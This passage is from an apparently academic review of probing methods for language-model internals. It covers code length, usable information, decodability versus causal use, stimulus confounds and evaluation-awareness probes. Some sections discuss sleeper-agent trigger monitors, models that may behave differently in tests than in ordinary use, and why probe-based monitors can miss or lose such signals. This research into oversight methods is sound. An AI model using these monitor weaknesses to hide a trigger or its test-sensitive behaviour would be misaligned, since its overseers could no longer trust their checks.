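1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both of them train a probe on those labels, with the same random seed and training procedure, so that they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
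4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the total each time, until the last probe has trained on half the labels and encodes the other half.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

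A probe that learns quickly needs few bits to encode the labels in later blocks of data. If another probe reaches the same final accuracy only after seeing most of the data, its total code is longer because its early mistakes added bits.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random-tag control. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so it could memorise a lot. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in kilobits. Sending all the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

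| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave the random tags a shorter code. Code length also distinguished the two contextual layers more reliably. Which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, while the difference in code length was clear for all five seeds.

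However, the comparison with random tags is less impressive than it looks. A probe has to memorise random tags word by word, so Alice must send nearly all the bits of a tag for each new word. With 40,000 distinct words at 4 bits each, that would be 160,000 bits however good the representation was. Real tags follow patterns that carry over to new words, so the longer code for the control task reflects the labels as well as the activations.

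Comparing representations on the same labels avoids this problem. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy and an untrained version reached 95.7%. Their code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The untrained version had kept ELMo's word embeddings, which had a code length of 462 kilobits on their own. The trained layer's code was 270 kilobits shorter than that and the untrained layer's was 168 shorter, so an untrained network is a strong baseline even by this measure.

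Code length also depends on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that if the activations leave some uncertainty about the labels, even a perfect probe needs more bits for every additional label, so the total grows without limit. If a probe quickly becomes fairly accurate on one representation, and learns more slowly but ends up more accurate on another, the first can have the shorter code on a small dataset and the longer code on a large one. The paper proposes choosing an acceptable error rate in advance and counting only the bits above what that rate would require.

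### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. Intercepted messages in a strong cipher have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. So Xu and colleagues first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

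$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from having $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, it is $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the regression explains, multiplied by that variance.

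Computation can create usable information. Suppose an activation contains two independent features $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. A linear probe on $(a, b)$ can do no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer computes $ab$ and stores it as a third number, the linear probe can read the label perfectly, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, which applies only to predictors with unlimited power.

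Hewitt and Liang favour simple probes as a safeguard against memorising. Here, choosing a linear probe instead means adopting the hypothesis that the network stores the variable in a linear form. A researcher needs a reason for that hypothesis, for example that later layers begin by applying linear maps.

Hewitt and colleagues used the definition to ask what a layer adds to a baseline. The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's. That can mislead when the two contain different things. A layer that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love" would score below the word embeddings, because most words aren't ambiguous, yet it would hold exactly what the embeddings lack. Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

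$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The first probe receives the baseline and the activation side by side, and the second receives the baseline and a vector of zeros. When performance is measured as negative cross-entropy, the first probe's performance minus the second's estimates the conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B)$. If the probes could compute any function, this difference would match Pimentel and colleagues' gain, because $R$ determines the word. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer, so the two methods can disagree.

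Subtraction and conditional probing gave different results on the question Hewitt and Liang had left open, which of ELMo's layers is better for parts of speech. Subtraction put the first layer ahead of the second by 0.20 bits to 0.16, while conditional probing gave a smaller lead, 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, subtraction indicated that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the lost information was already available in the word embeddings. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern.

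### How much static word vectors already contain

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to broader claims about what language models learn. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died, and took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the analysis with static word embeddings, which reflect which words tend to appear together. He averaged the word vectors for names of several words. On Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the static vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B.

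Averaged word vectors can't tell Paris in Texas from Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article. These are the results for places and people that have one:

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
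| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz says that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, at predicting coordinates. They do match it on $R^2$, but Pythia's typical error is less than half theirs. The article vectors also have an advantage because places that share a name, such as Paris, have already been told apart, and because the datasets come from Wikipedia.

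To find out whether the language models and the static vectors contain the same information, Barenholtz split each activation in two. A penalised linear regression, fitted on training items only, predicted the activation $A$ from the static vector $S$ of the same name:

$$A = SB + (A - SB)$$

Here $B$ is the matrix of regression weights. Barenholtz then discarded the predicted part $SB$ and trained a new probe on the remainder. The predicted part accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but removing it lowered the probe's $R^2$ on Llama-2 from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death.

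Removing a third of the variance might damage any probe, whatever that third contained. Barenholtz's *variance-matched null* tests this by deleting random directions until the same share of variance has gone. The *shuffled-static null* repeats the regression with each static vector assigned to the wrong item, to check whether the fall is an artefact of the regression. Both left the probes almost unharmed, but neither is a very demanding test. Shuffled vectors presumably predict very little, so subtracting their predictions removes very little. Random directions spread over the whole space, while the static part occupies at most 300 dimensions. A covariance-matched null would reduce this difference.

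Even with perfect nulls, the fall in $R^2$ shows only that the two representations overlap. Static vectors also predict coordinates, so even if Llama-2 had an accurate internal map of the world, they would predict part of that map and the regression would remove it. Much of the overlap is information about countries. Using the average position of a place's country as its predicted position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country, $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less.

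A probe on what was left of Llama-2's activations still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the static part as well lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the ordering isn't linearly predictable from static vectors. Appending static vectors to Llama-2's activations raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01, and GloVe alone reached 0.47 for latitude on the same items, so conditional probing would show Llama-2 adding roughly 0.41 to GloVe. But probes on both kinds of representation failed on unfamiliar continents. When each continent in turn was left out of training, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the places it was tested on.

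Barenholtz found a similar overlap for inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the language models could make. The word vectors also identified emotions (0.84 to 0.88) in stories written by another language model that was told never to name them. Such stories can still contain related words, such as "funeral" in a story about grief. Barenholtz concludes that accurate probes can't establish that language models have world models, not that the models lack them.

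### What a conditional gain establishes

A positive gain shows that the activations help a certain kind of probe predict the variable when the probe already has the baseline. It doesn't show that the variable is in the activations. In the earlier example, the activation was $x = (t+f,\, f)$, where $t$ is truth and $f$ is an unrelated feature. With the first coordinate as the baseline, a probe classifies two statements in three correctly. Adding the second coordinate raises its accuracy to 100% because the probe can then subtract $f$, even though $f$ alone contains no information about truth.

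A probe's gain depends on the baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested whether activations predict which ingredients a model will avoid when it writes a recipe. The best probe was about 19 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer overall, but only 6.4 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer for each ingredient. Only the smaller margin reflects anything about the particular dish. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats baselines as part of the claim's definition rather than as extra performance figures.

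A gain can also shrink because the data has changed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between them. The probe's target was the studies' combined precision, and the baseline was their reported sampling errors. When Garg made the sampling errors dominate, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the most that a linear probe could gain from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop didn't show that the representation had deteriorated. That percentage depends on the probe family. With a mixture of linear and nonlinear probes, and the exact limit in place of a linear estimate, it was 78% before the change and 82% after.

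None of these quantities can show whether the model uses the variable. Two models could be identical through layer 15, while only one has later layers that depend on the direction that carries truth. Both would produce the same activations at layer 15 for every prompt, so every code length and conditional gain measured there would also be the same.

A probe can reveal more or less than a model's own answers do. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) found that a probe could read more about which words a speaker stresses from a contextual layer than from the word embeddings. When prompted with 500 examples, the same model got 62.0% right, no better than giving each word its usual label. In the recipe study, by contrast, the model's answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its behaviour with 87.8% accuracy, 4 points better than the best probe.

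*From Representation to Readout* (2026) tries to include use in the measurement. It compares a linear probe with the model's own unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, and calls the information that the unembedding can extract "used information". The comparison shows whether a layer holds the information in a form that the unembedding could read. However, a middle layer feeds into later layers, which may read the variable in some other form or overwrite it before it reaches the output.

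## The case for counting only what the model uses

Selectivity, code length and usable information don't depend on what the later layers do with a variable. This gives researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour a reason to set a stricter standard and count a probing result only if the behaviour depends on the variable.

A linear probe can easily read a variable that the model doesn't use. If a layer stores two numbers $a$ and $b$, a probe can perfectly read any weighted sum of them, including $a+b$ and $a-b$. Suppose the model's output depends only on $a-b$. A researcher who thinks the model uses $a+b$ will get a perfect probe score and still be wrong. When activations have thousands of dimensions, probes could support a great many wrong theories in this way. Belinkov attributes the problem to the probing procedure, in which researchers first train the model on its own task and then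 fit the probe without using that task.

A probe may be able to read whether a prompt is a test even if, as Barez and colleagues note is possible, the later layers never respond to that variable. A developer therefore can't conclude from the probe alone that the model behaves differently in tests, or that editing the variable would bring out its ordinary behaviour. Examining the probe more closely doesn't show whether the model uses the variable. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features that align best with a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. On the strict view, an accurate probe only suggests that the model uses a variable, and testing this requires changing the activations.

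### How unused variables become readable

The simplest explanation is that the variable came in with the input and no layer removed it. Information about a word stays in the residual stream until a layer writes something that cancels it, and training puts little pressure on layers to cancel it while the stream has spare capacity.

A variable can also be readable because it correlates with something the model does use. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, puzzles with several candidate answers and had it reason in writing. They probed the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one and went on to answer correctly. A probe for the name about to appear scored 97%, against 23% for guessing. A probe of the same design for the final answer scored 22%,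 against 19% for guessing. Yet one token before the model stated its answer in the conclusion, the final-answer probe reached 86%. Someone who probed only there might think they had found a settled decision, when the probe could just be detecting the next word. The ranking of the two probes reversed for a different model on different questions with a different kind of probe, so the result doesn't extend to all written reasoning.

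Some variables that can be read from a model may be by-products. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a transformation that the model needs at one position also runs at the others, where its result may not be used. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, suggest this may be why arithmetic could be read from their models even though the output did not seem to rely on it.

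A probe can also read information that appears too late for the model to use. In a language model, the last layer's output vector at an earlier token has no path to the prediction at the final token. A probe may read the answer from that vector very well, but changing the vector can't change that prediction.

### Training data in which a property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, were the first to test directly whether a model encodes properties its task doesn't require. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense alone couldn't help a model tell the three answers apart. This left 69,652 pairs for training. They did the same for the grammatical number of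 the subject and of the object, keeping only singulars.

For comparison, they trained identical models on equally large samples of the unrestricted data. Then they froze all the models and probed them with separate sentences in which the property varied. The words that indicated the property were different in the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising those words couldn't help. These are the results for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

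| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varied | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varied | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy. Starting the model from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones lowered it a lot, so much of the information the probe found had come from the pretrained embeddings and not from learning the inference task. The probe still did better than guessing when the model started from random embeddings.

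These models are old, and the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the accuracies are weak evidence about linear probes on current models. A model has no reason to use a property that never varies in training, but the trained model might still respond to that property when it does vary. Ravichander and colleagues didn't test this by changing tense inside the models and watching the answers. Their filtering was also imperfect, because their rule for identifying tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

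Their synthetic experiment partly addresses this gap. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the correct answer depended only on whether the two strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a c at a random later position. The c varied in training as pure noise, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the LSTM smaller, it did the task as well as before but the probe got worse at detecting the c, which suggests that incidental information depends partly on spare capacity.

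Ravichander and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use probes to identify the information a model relies on. The evidence supports that conclusion as a general warning, but it doesn't show which variables a trained model leaves unused. Finding those requires intervening on the model itself.

### Brackets

Interventions are easiest to interpret when the researcher knows what a correct algorithm has to track. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. The models got between 98.2% and 100% of the long-distance matches right.

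Sharma and colleagues then looked for three variables: depth, which is the number of brackets currently open; distance, which is how far apart two tokens are in the tree of nested brackets; and the top of the stack, which is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. In their largest base model, a linear probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. A classifier identified the top of the stack perfectly. The top of the stack could also be read from the model's attention, because at a closing bracket the second layer directed about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opener.

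Sharma and colleagues then deleted the depth probe's direction from the residual stream, which didn't lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace that encoded distance didn't lower it either, although deleting two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 points on average. But blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. They concluded that all three variables could be read from the models, but that the models used only the top of the stack.

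These numbers are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they appear. Distance is a poor example of a readable variable, because its probe had an $R^2$ of −0.17. The probe's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, even if they put the distances in roughly the right order. The interventions also differ in kind. Blocking attention cuts off all information from the opener, in whatever form, whereas deleting a direction removes one encoding of one variable. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the direction for the top of the stack, the effect was also far smaller than 97 points. By the test they applied to depth and distance, the top of the stack would have looked mostly unused as well.

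Another experiment had the opposite result. Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Removing the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the correct opener by 0.78 to 0.89, so those directions do help find the bracket. Timing may explain the contradiction. The depth and distance probes read the residual stream after the second layer, when attention has already fetched the bracket. If the deletions also took place there, they came too late to affect the search and would show only that the final readout doesn't need depth or distance.

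There is a more general problem with concluding that a model doesn't use a variable because deleting a direction had no effect. Researchers have challenged this inference even for amnesic probing, the best-known method of this kind. The deletion may leave the variable readable in another form, which a refit check can detect by training a new probe on the edited activations. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that steering Llama-2-7B along the direction of an unpenalised regression probe did no better than no steering, while steering along the direction of a probe with a penalty on large weights roughly halved the error. A null result for one probe's direction therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the variable.

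### Digits in another base

Darade and Thorat avoided deletion in their main test. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, and the digit at position 2, counting from zero at the right, is 3. The formula computes $7^2 = 49$, divides 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, rounds down to 10, and takes the remainder on division by 7, which is 3. If a network worked this way, its activations should contain the intermediate results.

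The networks answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly. Linear probes on the token for $D$ recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and both the quotient and its rounded value with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. Alone, these results would make a persuasive case that the networks follow the formula.

Darade and Thorat tested it by changing what the output tokens received from the token for $D$. They ran the network on a second question, the donor, and substituted the donor's information wherever the output tokens attended to the $D$ token. Everything else came from the original question. If the output relied on a quotient stored at that token, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$, and therefore a different quotient, should disrupt the answer.

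When the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the networks kept their original answer every time. When it differed only in $D$, they never kept the original answer and gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The digit position was evidently the only information affecting the answer that the output tokens took from that token, even though a probe could read the quotient there almost perfectly.

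This is stronger evidence than the bracket deletions, since the substituted vectors came from real questions and the same intervention had a complete effect in one condition and none in the other two. But it supports only a narrow claim, because Darade and Thorat tested one route through the network. A search for other important routes suggested that information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output tokens mostly separately. The network may combine it there in a way that resembles the formula, but Darade and Thorat didn't work out that step.

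Unlike the intervention, the comparison with untrained networks shows that much of the arithmetic was readable before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. For $B^D$, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score, but for the quotients it never closed more than about a third. So even where a probe read part of the apparent algorithm with an $R^2$ of 0.96, much of that score came from the architecture and the way the questions were written.

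### Influence without readability

A model might also use information that a probe fails to find, which would be a problem for anyone who treats a failed probe as proof of absence. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for both this mismatch and its reverse, information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, in a vision transformer they had trained to count simple shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and adds one extra token, called CLS, from which the classifier normally takes its answer.

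Huang and Chang copied activations between pairs of images. In one pair, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second only the square. Copying the square's token from the first image into the second at a middle layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The square was in both images, so its token must have carried information about the rest of the scene. Yet linear probes did poorly at reading the total count from object tokens in the middle layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy on object tokens, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect.

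The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. A probe read the count from it with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Parts of this pattern have fairly ordinary explanations. If the classifier reads only CLS, object tokens must eventually become irrelevant, because they can't affect CLS after the last attention step. Later layers can also write the original image's count back into CLS from the object tokens, which the copying left unchanged, so the CLS token's lack of influence in the middle layers doesn't mean that the model discards what is there. Huang and Chang offer much the same account and call it preliminary.

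The probes may have scored poorly on the influential object tokens because of the variable they were trained to predict. Copying one token from an image with three objects into a version with a single object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The token may have carried a rough signal that there was more to count, which a probe for the exact total, from 1 to 10, could miss. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 dimensions, so some of their low scores could come from too little data. The study used one model and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that a token's influence and probe accuracy don't always match, but not how often they differ.

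Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the same mismatch in language models on a larger scale. He tested six models of seven to nine billion parameters on twelve simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's opposite. For each task, he computed a "function vector" by averaging the activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. He then added this vector to the model's activations on new prompts. To see whether the answer was readable without the added vector, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to intermediate layers.

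In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering with the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, although the lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. Only 3 combinations showed the reverse. The widest gap for naming capitals was in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the correct token was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time.

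The title overstates what this comparison shows. The logit lens isn't a trained probe, and it can miss information that the model stores in a form its unembedding doesn't read. When Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe with a control for memorising, it recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The scoring was also easier on steering, which succeeded if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens of output, while the lens had to predict the answer's first token as the next token. Even after successful steering on capitals, the lens score never rose above 7.8% in that model, which suggests that the lens was often scored on the wrong token, or on the right one too early.

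Steering a model is also different from finding a variable that it uses. A function vector can start a computation that the model wasn't performing, in which case we wouldn't expect to find the answer in the original activations. The counting experiment, though small, is therefore better evidence of influence without readability than the function vector study.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical ability

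If models relied on the syntax that a probe reads, one might expect those with more readable syntax to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

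Across models, the probes' accuracy barely predicted BLiMP scores. The most successful probe accounted for about 5% of the variation, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.117$). When Agarwal and colleagues examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relationship only for the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings predicted performance on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to those similarities.

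Within each model, they also looked at the link that mattered most for a given pair, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated tests would agree about as often. If each independently succeeded on 70% of sentences, they would agree on 58%.

These results are a good reason not to use a syntax probe's accuracy to measure grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence that the models don't use syntax. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, and 32 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. All the models might also encode enough syntax for the task, and other abilities might account for the differences in their scores. The probes also tested only for trees in one annotation scheme, and a model could rely on a different description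 of the same sentence.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes trained to tell whether a sentence is grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. Comparing probabilities usually worked better, but on some BLiMP sets the probes were better at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in nearly all the models. On those sets, some of the information about grammar that a probe can read apparently doesn't reach the model's predictions.

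### What a readable signal is good for

Defenders of plain probing can accept most of these findings and still reject the strict standard. A monitor, such as the one for sleeper agents, only has to detect a state, and it can do that using a by-product that the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues similarly argue that a system that reuses a model's activations for another task can use whatever they contain, whether or not the original model did.

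Unused information is also evidence about training. Training made $B^D$ almost perfectly readable at the $D$ token in the base-digit networks, which is a fact about what they learned even if the output never uses it there. Belinkov gives an example of how such descriptions can be useful. Probing and other methods had suggested that the lower layers of language models deal with local patterns and the higher ones with wider context, which led engineers to build a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately. Darade and Thorat don't recommend abandoning probes, because the probes gave them a precise hypothesis to test.

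This reply supports the claim that a variable is readable. Given a comparison with the input or an untrained network, it also supports the claim that the model or its training made the variable easier to read. It supports the claim that a monitor detects what it should on the inputs on which it has been tested. It does not support the claim that a variable explains how the model performs its task, or that editing the variable would change the output. A developer could thus use a probe for evaluation awareness to find which prompts the model distinguishes as tests, but this would not show that the model's behaviour in those tests is unrepresentative.

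Even for a monitor, whether the model uses a variable has some bearing on whether the signal will last. Further training that removed a variable the model needs would hurt performance, but it could remove an unused one without doing so. Ravichander and colleagues' smaller LSTMs, for example, lost information about the irrelevant letter without getting worse at their task. A developer whose monitor relies on an unused variable should expect to retest it whenever the model changes.

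The strict standard is hard to apply because whether a model uses a variable depends on the inputs. In a sleeper agent, deleting the representation of the trigger would change nothing on ordinary prompts, because they don't contain the trigger. Researchers who ran their interventions only on those prompts would classify the variable as unused, even though it controls the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

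## Does the stimulus set isolate the variable?

Control tasks, code lengths and interventions don't test whether the researcher's labels isolate the intended variable. A truth probe learns from statements labelled true or false. If the true statements are also longer, the same labels would train a length probe equally well, and the researcher can't tell from the dataset which probe they have built. The researcher has to separate the variables when choosing the stimuli, the texts that the model will process.

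### How a correlate gets into a probe

Suppose an activation is a sum of attributes such as truth, length and topic, and attribute $j$ contributes an amount $a_j$ along its own direction $v_j$. The difference-of-means direction is then

$$w = \sum_j \left(\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}\right) v_j$$

where the bars are averages within each class. Every attribute whose average differs between the classes becomes part of the probe's direction. Logistic regression can give less weight to an attribute that predicts the labels poorly, but it has no reason to ignore one that predicts them well. If a correlate agrees with the label on 98% of the statements, a probe that reads only the correlate scores 98%.

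The two classes often differ in mundane ways. They may come from different datasets, or one may have longer sentences, other vocabulary or lettered answer options. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), probes on sentence embeddings predicted how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the right answer, higher than two of the three probes. With length controlled, the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while several older measures fell to zero or below. This control showed that the probes used information besides length, which their raw scores couldn't have shown.

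As with the probes for shared borders, shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe is reading the variable or a correlate, because it breaks the labels' connection with both. A permutation test has the same limitation, because it rules out only that the labels are unrelated to the activations.

### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, reproduced a common design in order to criticise it. To test whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, represents three kinds of reasoning differently, they took 250 questions for each kind from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for some observations. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy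 at layer 32 and passed a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles.

However, "deductive" and "from LogiQA" are labels for the same 250 questions, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark would be the same probe. Sahoo and colleagues therefore used regression to predict each activation from the question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the original separation.

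That fall was almost guaranteed. A regression on the benchmark predicts the average activation for that benchmark, so subtracting the prediction gives all three classes nearly the same average. Every difference in the sum above shrinks to about zero, leaving a linear probe almost nothing to use. The same would have happened even if the model had represented the kind of reasoning perfectly and the benchmarks had matched in every other way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. They leave a more informative test, regressing out only the number of options and the length, to later work.

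In their other checks, the probe stayed nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four options, so it doesn't need the number of options. They also report that the number of options alone gave an accuracy of 33.3%. This is odd because a classifier that used it properly would recognise every αNLI question and reach 67%. The study gives good reason to distrust a perfect score from this design, but it doesn't establish that the probe was detecting format.

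### Tests that look like tests

Probes for evaluation awareness face the same confound, because benchmark questions tend to have a distinctive format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates context from format with a crossed design, in which each format occurs in each context. Three benchmarks and a collection of real chats, matched for length, supplied the usual two classes. For the third group, a language model rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions. For the fourth, which needed conversational text from an evaluation, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test set.

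The probes read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the percentages that they classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and chats only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first row is convincing evidence that a probe trained on the usual contrast detects format. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality.

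The second row is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it to show that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. But the probe may instead have learned to recognise where each text came from, since it had seen examples from all four groups in training and an opening line from MuTual presumably contains little that marks it as part of a test. Testing the probe on evaluations and chats from new sources would help distinguish these explanations.

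### One task in 36 framings

A probe's direction can change with the wording of the prompt's introduction, even when the task text is identical. Researchers often build an evaluation-awareness direction by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six introductions of each kind into 36 framings, all with byte-identical task text. Each framing gave one difference-of-means direction per model.

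The score was the one used in earlier studies, the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Noël computed it on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that includes telling tests from real use. Here are three framings on four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same evaluation introduction, about a trial under human oversight, and differ only in the deployment introduction:

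| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
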